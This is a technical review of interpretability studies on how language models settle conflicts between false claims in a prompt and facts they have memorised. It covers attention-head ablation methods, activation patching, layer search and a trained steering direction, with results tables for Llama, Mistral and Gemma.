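They then blocked the last position from attending to particular words. Blocking the words of the question had its effect first, so the last position apparently receives the question before it receives an answer. It takes in information from the false sentence later. When the model answered from memory, blocking its attention to the false capital made the true one more likely, as expected, but blocking its attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made the true capital less likely. So the sentence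 "The capital of France is London" supplies London, but its mention of France also helps the model retrieve Paris.

According to Jin and colleagues, the conflict arises in the later layers, where memory heads and context heads write different answers to the last position. Their method for controlling it, PH3, removes the heads that work against the answer the researcher wants. To score a head's support for the context answer, PH3

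1. runs the model on the normal prompt and saves every head's output;
2. runs it again with an unknown-word marker in place of the false capital;
3. reruns the normal prompt with all heads held at their saved outputs, except the head under test, which gets its output from the second run.

The score is the resulting change in the model's preference between the two answers. Holding the other heads fixed keeps their outputs from changing in response, so the score isolates one head's contribution better than simply removing the head does.

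PH3 can increase either memory answers or context answers, depending on which heads it removes. Across eight models and a set of questions about capitals, it raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7% and that of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The effect was weaker in some cases. In GPT-2 XL, context answers rose only from 40.8% to 68.9%, though combining PH3 with an added instruction raised them to 95.1%. Removing heads chosen on the capitals questions also worked for other facts, but less well. On questions about which country a place belongs to, GPT-2 XL's memory answers rose from 37.2% to 50.9%.

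Jin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of head may play mutually exclusive roles during a conflict. They warn that the heads may serve other functions, and they didn't measure how removing them affects the model's general abilities.

### Fakepedia

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, studied longer false texts. They started with facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and replaced the answer in each, producing 21,308 false facts. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style paragraph implying each one, for example that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, and they called the collection Fakepedia. In a harder version, the paragraph implies the false fact only in combination with another false fact.

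Models chose between the true answer and the one the paragraph supported. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they followed the paragraph, with and without an instruction to rely only on the context.

| Model (2023) | Direct, no instruction | Direct, with instruction | Two-step, no instruction | Two-step, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 92 | 49 | 60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
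| Llama 2 13B | 70 | 84 | 58 | 82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73 | 90 | 50 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November) | 27 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 28 | 5 | 50 |

GPT-4 Turbo's 1% is surprising, since Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually changed its original answer when given fluent false passages. The choice of facts may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 Turbo can probably recall any fact that GPT-2 XL can, and very reliably, while Xie and colleagues' questions covered many obscure subjects. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because the two larger Llama 2 models followed the paragraphs far more often than the smallest one.

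Monea and colleagues used a version of causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to see what differed inside the network. They ran GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B normally, then again with the subject's tokens replaced by non-text tokens, which made the original answer less likely. In a third run, they kept the replacement tokens but restored the original activations at one token position. The more this raised the answer's probability back toward its original level, the more the answer depended on those activations.

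When a model ignored the paragraph, MLP blocks at the subject's last token had a large effect, which fits the idea that they retrieve the stored fact. When a model followed the paragraph, no single component stood out, and Monea and colleagues concluded that following the context is a distributed process. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues' finding of context heads. Monea and colleagues damaged the subject and restored all layers at a position together, so their test was better suited to finding where the network uses the subject than to finding a few heads that copy the false answer.

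A classifier given 18 of these tracing measurements identified with 92.8% accuracy whether GPT-2 XL had followed the paragraph. The two kinds of answer therefore involve different computation, but this result doesn't explain what made the model give one kind rather than the other.

### Heads that change roles

The idea of fixed memory heads and context heads ran into trouble in 2025. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether a head keeps its role when the same false claim appears in a different form. They built six datasets, covering capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. Fouilhé and colleagues later used this collection under the name ParaConflict. Each fact comes in three forms:

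- a clean prompt, such as "The headquarters of Amazon are located in the city of";
- the same prompt after a false sentence that places the headquarters in Tokyo;
- a false paragraph that also describes Tokyo as the heart of Amazon's operations, followed by a question.

In tests on capitals, Li and colleagues found the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after a false sentence. After the false paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead. Removing one of them changed it by +0.13 after the sentence and by −0.17 after the paragraph. So that head lowered the probability of the context answer in one prompt and raised it in the other, although both prompts made the same false claim.

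The benefits of removing individual heads also didn't add up when several were removed together. With the false paragraph, the true capital started at a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of those heads alone had seemed to help.

Li and colleagues explain both results by saying that a head's role depends on its input. Removing an early head changes what later heads receive, and they may then do something else. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that has two layers, one head in each, and two tasks to learn, recalling facts and copying from the prompt. The first head records which word came before each position. The second uses that record to find the word to copy, but it also learns to recall facts. When both answers are available, the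 model gives the context answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄.

Here C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1 and C₃ = C₄ = 1, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side is about 2.7, so the model copies. Raising C₄ to 3 increases the right side to about 8.2, so the model recalls the fact.

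Suppose the model is copying its answer from the prompt, and a researcher labels both heads "context heads" and removes them. If the researcher had removed only the first head, the second could not have located the word to copy and would have recalled the fact instead. Removing the second head too prevents this recall.

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid this mistake. It tests each head on four examples in all three forms and keeps only heads whose scaling never hurts the desired answer. It then takes the best five or ten, depending on the model's size. For each new prompt, it runs the model once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. During a second run, it adds a multiple of the saved outputs, positive for some heads and negative for others. In the tiny transformer, this subtracts the second head's output from when it was copying, but leaves its output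 once it switches to recall.

The next table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over the six datasets. The one-run version uses the same heads as JuICE but scales them directly.

| Model and method | Clean prompt (%) | False sentence (%) | False paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unedited | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2B, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
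| Gemma 2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, one run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

For both models, JuICE almost cancelled the effect of the false text, even though it chose its heads using capitals alone. So the true answer was still recoverable even when the unedited model almost never gave it. The results were weaker for some other models. Phi-2, for example, reached only about 50% with false paragraphs.

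JuICE can also make a model favour the context. On five tests of whether a model follows the prompt, including one where it must give a familiar proverb a new ending, JuICE raised Gemma's average score from 45.0% to 66.2% and Llama 3's from 43.4% to 66.8%. The method requires a second run of the model and some extra memory.

### What decides between the answers

These studies explain fairly well how both Paris and London can reach the last position, but not why the model chooses one over the other on a particular prompt. In the tiny transformer, four fixed numbers determine the choice, but Li and colleagues note that in practice these numbers should vary with the input. They must vary a lot, because rewording the question alone can greatly shift the answer. Monea and colleagues also ended by asking what determines whether a model recalls a fact or follows the context.

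Each head might respond only to its own input, and the network would then give the answer that the heads promote more strongly in total, with no separate step that chooses between the prompt and prior knowledge. Pham and colleagues found evidence compatible with this when they studied conflicts between facts stored in the weights: no heads appeared to specialise in resolving conflicts generally. Alternatively, the network might first compute which source to use and then adjust many heads to match. A head that changes roles between prompts would fit either explanation.

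Minder and colleagues favour the second view. They argue that a model able to follow instructions about which source to use must obtain both the prior answer and the context answer, and choose between them. In their view, the earlier work on attention heads didn't address whether or how the model makes that choice. Most of those experiments changed the false claim, its wording or the heads. Isolating the choice would require pairs of prompts that differ only in the intent, meaning which source the model is told to use.

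## A task that isolates the choice, and the layers where it appears

Minder and colleagues isolated the choice between sources by giving a model the same false context and question twice and changing only the instruction. They call this the controllable context sensitivity task. In the example of France and London, the right answer is Paris when the prompt includes "Ignore the context" and London when it includes "Only listen to the context". Both prompts contain the same facts, so any difference between the two runs must come from the instruction.

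### Scoring in pairs

A model gets credit for a question and its context only if it answers correctly under both intents. For N such pairs,

pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ Cᵢ · Pᵢ.

Cᵢ is 1 if the model gives the context answer to pair i when told to use the context, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢ is 1 if it gives the prior answer when told to ignore the context, and 0 otherwise.

A model that always copies the context gets every C right and every P wrong. Each product is then zero, so its pair accuracy is zero even though it answered half of the prompts correctly. A model that always answers from memory also scores zero. Any model that gives the same answer to both prompts fails the pair, because the two right answers differ. Picking a source at random for each prompt would score 25%. A pair accuracy of 95% requires at least 95% correct answers under each intent.

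### Paragraphs, two-step facts and sums

The main dataset uses the false paragraphs from Fakepedia and covers 23 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. One paragraph is about Pasi Rautiainen, who supposedly moved to Tunisia in the early 2000s and became an honorary citizen in 2015. The model must complete "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of". The context answer is Tunisia and the prior answer is Finland. This item does not fully separate context from prior knowledge, because the paragraph also calls him Finnish-born, so a model that is supposed to ignore the paragraph could still get "Finland" from it.

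The second dataset uses Fakepedia's harder, two-step version. For example, given a context in which London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, the model must name the country Tunis is in. The answer should be France if the model uses the context and Tunisia if it ignores it.

The third dataset consists of short sums with at most two operations, where the context gives part of the sum a new value. For the question "(5 + 1) / 2 =" with the context "5 = 9", the prior answer is

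(5 + 1) / 2 = 3,

and the context answer is

(9 + 1) / 2 = 5.

The context doesn't state the result of the sum, and the 5 in "5 = 9" matches the result only by coincidence. So the model can't look up the answer, as it can with "Tunisia" in a paragraph. It has to accept the new value and then calculate with it. In this dataset, "prior knowledge" means the ordinary meaning of the digits rather than a fact about the world.

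Minder and colleagues wrote the intent in two formats. One is a plain instruction, such as "Only consider the context in answering the query." The other is a number, with "Context weight: 1" for using the context and "Context weight: 0" for ignoring it. The number format tests whether a model has learned the task or relies on its general ability to follow English instructions.

### How well models do the task

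The experiments covered three open models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some versions had no preparation, while others had ten worked examples at the start of the prompt (in-context learning). These examples can repeat the same paragraph with opposite instructions. For instance, one paragraph says that Bamako is in Peru and is the capital of "Lima". The answer given is "Lima" when the instruction is to use the paragraph and "Mali" when the instruction is to ignore it.

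The researchers fine-tuned the remaining versions on 2,048 examples from the main dataset. They used QLoRA, a memory-saving method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and applied it only to the attention components. The table gives Llama's pair accuracy on the main dataset.

| Llama 3.1 8B version | Intent as instruction (%) | Intent as number (%) |
|---|---|---|
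| Instruct, no preparation | 45 | 6 |
| Instruct, ten demonstrations | 92 | 56 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 95 | 94 |
| Base, no preparation | 0 | 0 |
| Base, ten demonstrations | 25 | 31 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 83 | 88 |

Without demonstrations or fine-tuning, the instruct model got fewer than half of the pairs right, even when the prompt stated the intent in plain English. Part of the reason may be the fixed message at the top of its prompts, which asked for a one-word answer "considering the provided context". That message stayed in place even when the next instruction was to ignore the context, so the two somewhat contradicted each other. Ten demonstrations raised the model's score to 92%, which suggests that it could already do most of the task and mainly needed to learn what the prompt was asking for. The study gives slightly lower figures when it describes its first comparison, about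 88% with demonstrations and 90% after fine-tuning.

The base model scored zero without preparation, as expected of a model not trained to follow instructions. Demonstrations helped it much less than they helped the instruct model.

A model fine-tuned with the number format also did well when the intent came as an instruction, but fine-tuning with instructions didn't carry over well to the numbers. Minder and colleagues find this intuitive, because an instruct model has already learned to follow English instructions but hasn't been taught what a context weight of zero means.

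The other two model families show the same large gain from fine-tuning, although Gemma's final score is lower.

| Model, intent as instruction | Instruct, no preparation (%) | Base, ten demonstrations (%) | Instruct, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 25 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10 | 23 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44 | 0 | 84 |

Without preparation, Mistral scored 10%, which is worse than choosing a source at random, so it must have given the same answer under both intents most of the time.

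After fine-tuning on single-step paragraphs, Llama also improved on tasks outside its training data. It scored 92% on the two-step version, up from 35% without preparation, and 53% on arithmetic, up from 31%. The model therefore learned something more general than how to handle Fakepedia paragraphs, but it did much better when the answer was a word in the context. With demonstrations instead of fine-tuning, performance fell significantly on the two-step questions as well. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their methods seem to work better when the model can copy the answer directly from the context.

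The layer search needed a model with high scores, because comparing a model's two runs on a pair can show how it switches between sources only if it does switch. The search therefore used the fine-tuned Llama instruct model with plain instructions. Its results describe a model trained for this task, and that training changed attention, the same kind of component the search examined.

### What to patch

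The search uses activation patching, which copies activations from a run on a source prompt into a run on a target prompt. The researchers patched the output of whole attention blocks at the last token. Only attention can bring information to that token from earlier positions, so both the intent and the facts in the context must reach it through attention.

Minder and colleagues first tried a simpler method, patching the entire residual stream at one layer. In Llama, the intent switched after layer 16. But the residual stream at that point combines the output of all the layers so far, so patching it shows that the information is present by then without identifying which layers added it. It also can't reveal a later layer that counteracts the patched answer.

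With attention outputs, the researchers can patch any subset of layers, from none, which leaves the target run unchanged, to all, which reproduces the source run exactly if the prompts end in the same token. The shared token gives the last position the same starting vector as in the source run, and patching every layer gives it the same additions. Since patching every layer works, the problem is to find a small subset that also works.

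Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, subsets of layers. Testing every subset on a single pair of prompts would take about 50 days at a thousand tests a second. Testing each layer on its own would be quick but would miss effects that only appear when several layers change together.

### Reading an answer before the model has finished

The shortcut requires a way to tell which answer the model is moving towards at each layer. One way is the logit lens, which applies the network's last step directly to the vectors from an earlier layer. It works poorly in early layers because the vectors there aren't yet in the form that the last step needs.

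Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, instead use the model itself as the reader. In their token-identity version, the researcher

1. runs the model on the prompt of interest and saves the vector at one position after one layer;
2. prepares a second prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?";
3. runs the model on this second prompt, replaces the vector at the question mark with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish.

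The repetitions encourage the model to output whatever word the inserted vector represents. If the model gives "London" a probability of 0.9, London can be read from that vector.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well such readings from intermediate layers matched the model's eventual next word. They compared the token-identity method with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which uses examples to learn a separate linear conversion from each layer to the last. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, it beat both lenses from layer 10 onwards.

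The readings need some care because the layers that run after the insertion still have all the model's stored knowledge. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, these layers can add information that the saved vector didn't contain. A vector holding only something like "capital of France" might produce "Paris" in the second run, even if the original run had not yet retrieved it. A reading of "London" is better evidence that the vector contained the answer, because neither the model's stored knowledge nor the second prompt supplies it. A vector that held only an instruction to copy from the context would not produce "London", since the second prompt doesn't include that context.

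### The search, step by step

Minder and colleagues look for a continuous block of layers first and add individual later layers if necessary.

1. They patch layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, until the source answer reaches a probability of at least 0.88 in the reading at some layer. This fixes the upper end of the block.
2. They remove layers from the bottom of the block one at a time, and stop when removing another would push the best reading below 0.88. What remains is the base range.
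3. They check the model's actual output. If the source answer is ahead of the target answer by at least 0.3 in probability, the search is over.
4. If it isn't, a later layer must be suppressing the source answer. They find the first layer above those already patched where the reading changes by more than 0.05, patch that layer as well, and return to step 3.

Suppose the source prompt asks for the capital of France and the target prompt asks for the capital of Italy, both with the instruction to ignore the context. The aim is to make the target run answer Paris instead of Rome. In Llama, the first step ended with layers 0 to 21 patched, and the second step cut this to layers 15 to 21. Paris was then readable with high probability between layers 17 and 23, but its probability fell afterwards. The fourth step traced this drop to layer 24, and patching that layer too made Paris the final answer.

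Each stage moves through the layers at most once, so a model with L layers needs at most about 3L patched runs, or fewer than 100 for Llama. The search takes linear time in the sense that the maximum number of runs grows in proportion to L. Each run also requires a reading at every layer, and counting these separately would bring the total to about 3,000, still far below 4.3 billion.

The drawback of this speed is that the search finds one set of layers that works, which may not be the smallest or the only one. The search also assumes that the important layers are mostly adjacent. If the crucial layers were 5 and 20, the base range would have to include the 14 layers between them, even if those had no effect.

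### Separating the intent from the answers

Minder and colleagues ran this search on three kinds of prompt pair. In each kind, the source and target prompts differ in only one respect.

| What they were looking for | Same in both prompts | Source prompt | Target prompt | Change they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, towards the prior answer | Context says London; question about France | "Ignore the context" | "Only listen to the context" | London to Paris |
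| Intent, towards the context answer | Context says London; question about France | "Only listen to the context" | "Ignore the context" | Paris to London |
| Prior answer | Context says London; "Ignore the context" | Question about France | Question about Italy | Rome to Paris |
| Context answer | Question about France; "Only listen to the context" | Context says London | Context says Rome | Rome to London |

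A head that carries "London" to the last position should matter when the context changes from London to Rome, while a component that encodes which source to use should matter when only the instruction changes.

The researchers first found most of the sets of layers in Llama by hand, and later replaced the plots of those sets with the output of the algorithm. They kept the earlier plots in an appendix and note that these also reflect the model's actual behavior.

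| What they were looking for | Layers found by the algorithm | Layers reported earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, towards the prior answer | 12–16 | 12–16 |
| Intent, towards the context answer | 13–15 | 12–16 |
| Prior answer | 15–21 and 24 | 13–18 and 24 |
| Context answer | 15–25 and 30 | 24–31 |

### The intent comes first

Patching attention in layers 12 to 16 switched the answer from London to Paris and from Paris to London. These five layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain 160 attention heads, so this locates the effect much less precisely than identifying individual heads would. But Dotsinski and colleagues had looked for a small set of decisive heads in this model and found none, and a search over whole layers doesn't require such a set to exist.

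The switch has two possible explanations. Layers 12 to 16 might write the answer into the residual stream, so that patching them replaces "Paris" with "London". Or they might write only whether to use the prompt or prior knowledge, and later layers would then retrieve the matching answer.

The readings favour the second explanation. When the researchers patched in the intent to use the context, "London" had a low probability in the readings until after layer 24, about eight layers after the patched ones. If the patched layers had already written "London" in a readable form, its probability should have risen much sooner. The vector after layer 16 contained enough information to make the model answer "London" later, but the readings did not yet show that information as "London".

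Layer 24 provides further support. When the source and target asked about different countries, an unpatched layer 24 worked against the patched answer, so the search had to patch it too. When only the intent differed, the model gave the new answer even with layer 24 unpatched. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that layer 24 helps to load either the prior answer or the context answer, depending on the intent. It would also explain why the "suppression" occurs. Patching the last token doesn't change the question about Italy earlier in the prompt, so an unpatched layer 24 can still attend to it and bring in Rome.

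The order is less clear for the prior answer. In the example with France and Italy, Paris was readable from about layer 17, immediately after the layers that carry the intent, but the layers that carried Paris overlapped with the intent layers. The reader may also have produced Paris from the model's own knowledge, as described above. The evidence that the intent comes before the answer is therefore mostly the result for London.

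A stricter test would also vary the facts. In the intent experiments, the source and target prompts contain the same context and question, so the patched activations could carry an early, unreadable form of the answer along with the intent. Suppose the source prompt were instead "The capital of Poland is Rome. Only listen to the context", followed by a question about Poland. Patching layers 12 to 16 from this prompt into the prompt about France with "Ignore the context" should produce London if those layers carry only the intent, and Rome if they carry the answer.

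### More than one set of layers works

The two sets of layers for the context answer look quite different. Patching layers 24 to 31 was enough to change Rome to London, and so was patching layers 15 to 25 plus layer 30. The search stops at the lowest upper end that works, so it stopped at layer 25 and never tested layers 24 to 31. Information about the context answer can evidently reach the final output by more than one route.

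Minder and colleagues argue that the model likely has separate mechanisms for the prior and context answers because the two enter at different layers. The sets they found by hand share only layer 24, with layers 13 to 18 and 24 for the prior answer and layers 24 to 31 for the context answer. But in the algorithm's sets, every layer for the prior answer is also in the set for the context answer, so those sets alone would not support the argument.

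The early experiments that patched the whole residual stream give better evidence of a difference. In them, the prior answer arrived mostly after layer 18 and was complete after layer 24, while the context answer arrived mainly between layers 24 and 28. The two answers therefore seem to arrive at different times, even though the sets of layers overlap.

Some sets failed, so the transfer depends on which layers are patched. Patching only layers 15 and 16 didn't make the source's prior answer likely at any layer, so later layers must help to load it. When the researchers left layer 24 out of the set for the context answer, patching layers 15 to 23, 25 and 30, the source answer didn't become the most probable reading at any layer. All the sets that transferred an answer include layer 24.

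### Do the MLP blocks matter?

Minder and colleagues leave the MLP blocks out of the search, despite evidence that these blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. They argue that the model retrieves this knowledge at earlier positions, such as the word "France", so the MLP blocks at the last token should matter little for which fact the model outputs.

They tested this by patching the MLP outputs at all 32 layers, using prompts that differ only in the prior answer. The source answer's average probability in the readings peaked at 54%, at layer 27. Patching attention in just seven layers gave 86% at the same layer.

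That supports the focus on attention, but 54% is high for components thought to do little. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks at the last token may convert information into a form that later layers can read. If so, replacing their outputs would disturb the answer even though the blocks hadn't retrieved it. They ran this check only for the prior answer, so MLP blocks may still help to process the intent.

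### From a block of layers to one layer

Minder and colleagues used the search to choose the layer in which to look for a direction. They picked the last layer of the base range for the intent, by which point the attention layers that bring in the intent have finished. This was layer 16 in Llama, and their code repository lists layer 16 for Mistral and layer 27 for Gemma. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers each and Gemma has 42, so the chosen layer is about halfway through the first two models and nearly two-thirds of the way through Gemma.

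Researchers can choose a layer with much less work. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares average activations at the last token with and without a conflicting passage, and picks the layer where the two are least similar. This method finds the layer where the passage changes the activations most, but changing the activations at a different layer may influence the answer more.

The intent has only two values, using the context or ignoring it. If the vector after layer 16 already encodes that choice but not yet the answer, changing the vector's component along one direction might be enough to switch the choice, without replacing the outputs of five attention layers.

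## One direction that sets which source the model uses

After layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream at the last token is a vector of 4,096 numbers that encodes much more than the intent. Minder and colleagues hypothesised that the intent is encoded along a single direction. If so, swapping the coordinate along that direction should change the answer without changing the rest of the vector.

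### Splitting the activation

Let h be the vector at the last token after layer 16, and u a direction, written as a column of numbers. The split uses the matrix

P = uuᵀ,

whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times uⱼ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part of it that lies along u and removes the rest. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, then

h = Ph + (I − P)h.

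If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the coordinate of h along u is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so Ph is 3u, or (1.8, 2.4). The remainder, (3.2, −2.4), is at right angles to u.

Minder and colleagues call the line through u a one-dimensional subspace. For Llama, P has nearly 17 million entries, but the 4,096 numbers in u determine all of them, so they only have to find u.

The swap uses a source prompt and a target prompt with the same context and question but opposite intents. If hₛ and hₜ are their activations, the patched activation is

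h̃ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₛ.

This is the one-direction patch from the start of the report, written with a matrix.

### Training the direction

Minder and colleagues find u by training, with a method based on an earlier technique called distributed alignment search. In that technique, researchers start with a guess about a variable in the model's computation, here "which source to use". They then look for a subspace that behaves like that variable when they swap the subspace's values between runs.

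Each training step goes as follows:

1. run the model on the source prompt, for example the one with "Ignore the context", and save its activation after layer 16;
2. run the model on the target prompt, which has "Only listen to the context", and replace the part along the current u with the saved one;
3. let layers 17 to 31 finish, and read off the probability of the source prompt's answer, Paris;
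4. adjust u to make that probability higher.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Over N pairs, training minimises the loss

J(P) = −(1/N) · Σₙ log p̃(aₙ | tₙ; P, sₙ),

where sₙ and tₙ are the two prompts in pair n, aₙ is the right answer to the source prompt, and p̃ is its probability in the patched run. Suppose there are two pairs, and the patched runs give the source answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. With natural logarithms the loss is (0.11 + 0.69)/2, or about 0.40. A better u that raised the second probability to 0.8 would cut the loss to about 0.16.

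The training pairs go both from context to prior and from prior to context. This rules out a direction that only makes London less likely, because London must become more likely in half of the pairs. Minder and colleagues also kept only pairs that the fine-tuned model answered correctly under both intents, because otherwise some source runs would have supplied the wrong choice.

Taking the difference in means would have been much simpler, but it captures anything that differs between the two conditions, whether or not it affects the answer. Training selects u for its effect on the answer, which makes u a good candidate for controlling which source the model uses. It doesn't show whether the unedited model relies on the same direction, a question taken up later.

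### Replacing the instruction with a number

The swap still needs a second run with a written instruction. Minder and colleagues then removed both, leaving only the context and the question in the prompt, and set the coordinate to a fixed number:

h̃ = (I − P)h + c · u.

For Llama, c is set to +6 to make the model use the context and to −6 to make it use prior knowledge. These values were chosen by their performance on a validation set, which is examples kept apart for such choices.

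In the two-dimensional example, the part of h at right angles to u is (3.2, −2.4). Setting the coordinate to −6 adds −6u, which is (−3.6, −4.8), and gives

h̃ = (3.2, −2.4) + (−3.6, −4.8) = (−0.4, −7.2).

Setting it to +6 gives (6.8, 2.4) instead.

The model reads the same prompt twice: "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" It gets the pair right if it answers London when the coordinate is set to +6 and Paris when it is set to −6. Without the edit, it would give the same answer both times and its pair accuracy would be zero, so any score above zero in this test must come from changing the coordinate.

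The test is also harder than the task u was trained on. During training, every prompt contained an instruction and every swapped coordinate came from a real run. In the study's chart, the coordinates that Llama produces by itself run only from about −3 to 2, so the settings of ±6 are well outside that range.

### Setting a coordinate and adding to it

The more common kind of steering adds the same vector to every activation. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* does this with

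h̃ = h + αv,

where v is the average activation for questions alone minus the average for the same questions after a conflicting passage. Setting α to 1 therefore shifts an activation by the whole average difference, in the direction of prior knowledge.

Adding the same multiple of u to every prompt preserves the differences between their coordinates along u, while setting the coordinate to a fixed value removes them. If two prompts have coordinates 3 and −1, adding −4u moves them to −1 and −5. They are still four units apart, and the first may not have moved far enough to change the answer. Setting both coordinates to −6 makes them equal, however strongly each prompt led the model to rely on the context beforehand.

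Setting the component along u to c is the same as adding (c − h · u)u to the activation h, so the amount added depends on the prompt. In the worked example, this moves the component by nine units, from 3 to −6. If the component were already −6, the activation wouldn't change.

This makes setting the coordinate the more dependable choice for a user who wants the model to use only one source. But setting it erases whatever the network had stored along that direction. If the coordinate was higher for a reliable passage than for a dubious one, the edit removes that difference. Adding a smaller amount would shift both coordinates and keep their order.

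### Results in Llama

Minder and colleagues trained u in one version of Llama, the instruct model fine-tuned with plain instructions. They then used u in the other versions without retraining it. The table compares pair accuracy when the prompt states the intent and when the researchers leave the intent out and set the coordinate instead.

| Llama 3.1 8B version | Intent as instruction (%) | Steered instead (%) | Intent as number (%) | Steered instead (%) |
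|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 95 | 83 | 94 | 81 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 83 | 20 | 88 | 37 |
| Instruct, ten demonstrations | 92 | 83 | 56 | 83 |
| Base, ten demonstrations | 25 | 88 | 31 | 88 |
| Instruct, no preparation | 45 | 73 | 6 | 73 |
| Base, no preparation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each fine-tuned row covers two models, one trained with each intent format. In the other rows, the two steered scores match because the prompts differed only in how they stated the intent.

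In the model where u was trained, changing one number in one layer reproduces most of the written instruction's effect, reaching 83% compared with 95% for the instruction. The 95% comes from the study's direct comparison of instructions and steering; its first comparison gave about 90%.

Steering gave the instruct model 73% without any fine-tuning on this task, compared with 45% from a written instruction and 6% from a context weight of 0 or 1. Since the direction already works before fine-tuning, fine-tuning can't have created it from nothing. Minder and colleagues conclude that the model could already choose between sources and that setting the coordinate activates this ability.

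Written instructions sometimes work better than steering. With ten demonstrations, the same instruct model reached 92% with written instructions and 83% with steering.

With ten demonstrations, the base model scores 88% when steered, the highest of any Llama version, but only 25% with written instructions instead of steering. Evidently it can produce both answers but has trouble telling from the instruction which one to give. Without demonstrations its steered score is zero, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. The failure may have little to do with choosing a source, because the scoring requires an exact match and a base model that has seen no examples may not give a short answer in the expected form.

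The fine-tuned base models are the exception. They score 83% and 88% when the prompt states the intent, but only 20% and 37% with steering. Minder and colleagues suggest that these models' weights are probably the furthest from those of the model in which they trained u. That is a reasonable guess for Llama, but it looks incomplete given the other two model families.

### Gemma and Mistral

For each of the other families, Minder and colleagues repeated the whole procedure and trained a new u. The settings have little in common.

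| Model | Layer | Setting for context | Setting for prior | Range of the chart of unedited coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | +6 | −6 | −3 to 2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16 | −5 | +5 | −2 to 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | +150 | −100 | −20 to 120 |

Mistral's signs are the reverse of Llama's, but this has no significance. Replacing u with −u leaves P unchanged, so training can produce either, and which end of the line means "context" is arbitrary. The sizes aren't comparable either, because activations in different networks have different typical magnitudes. Zero isn't a neutral point, as Gemma shows, with its two settings on either side of 25.

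The next table gives the results with plain instructions, except in the rows that say otherwise.

| Version | Mistral, written (%) | Mistral, steered (%) | Gemma, written (%) | Gemma, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 92 | 74 | 84 | 48 |
| Instruct, fine-tuned on numbers | 92 | 8 | 85 | 23 |
| Base, fine-tuned | 97 | 40 | 78 | 8 |
| Base, fine-tuned on numbers | 95 | 55 | 81 | 5 |
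| Instruct, ten demonstrations | 36 | 81 | 85 | 74 |
| Base, ten demonstrations | 23 | 92 | 3 | 76 |
| Instruct, no preparation | 11 | 72 | 44 | 60 |

The study reports slightly different values elsewhere for two of the written scores: 0% for Gemma's base model with demonstrations and 10% for Mistral's unprepared instruct model.

In both Llama and Mistral, steering works in the instruct model before fine-tuning and works best in the base model with demonstrations. Mistral's base model goes from 23% to 92%.

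In all three families, the direction works much better in a base model that has only seen ten examples than in the same model after fine-tuning (88% versus 20% in Llama, 92% versus 40% in Mistral, and 76% versus 8% in Gemma). Training a base model on the task therefore seems to weaken the direction's effect on the answer, even though the model gets much better at the task.

Mistral's 8% is the hardest figure to explain by distance between weights. The two fine-tuned instruct versions start from identical weights and learn the same task from the same dataset, but one learns it with "Ignore the context" and the other with "Context weight: 0". Steering scores 74% in the first and 8% in the second, although both score 92% when the prompt states the intent. In Llama, the same change of format lowers the steering score by two points. Perhaps training on numbers led Mistral to record the choice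 along a different direction or in a different layer. Training a new u in the number-tuned model and measuring its angle to the old one would help distinguish these explanations.

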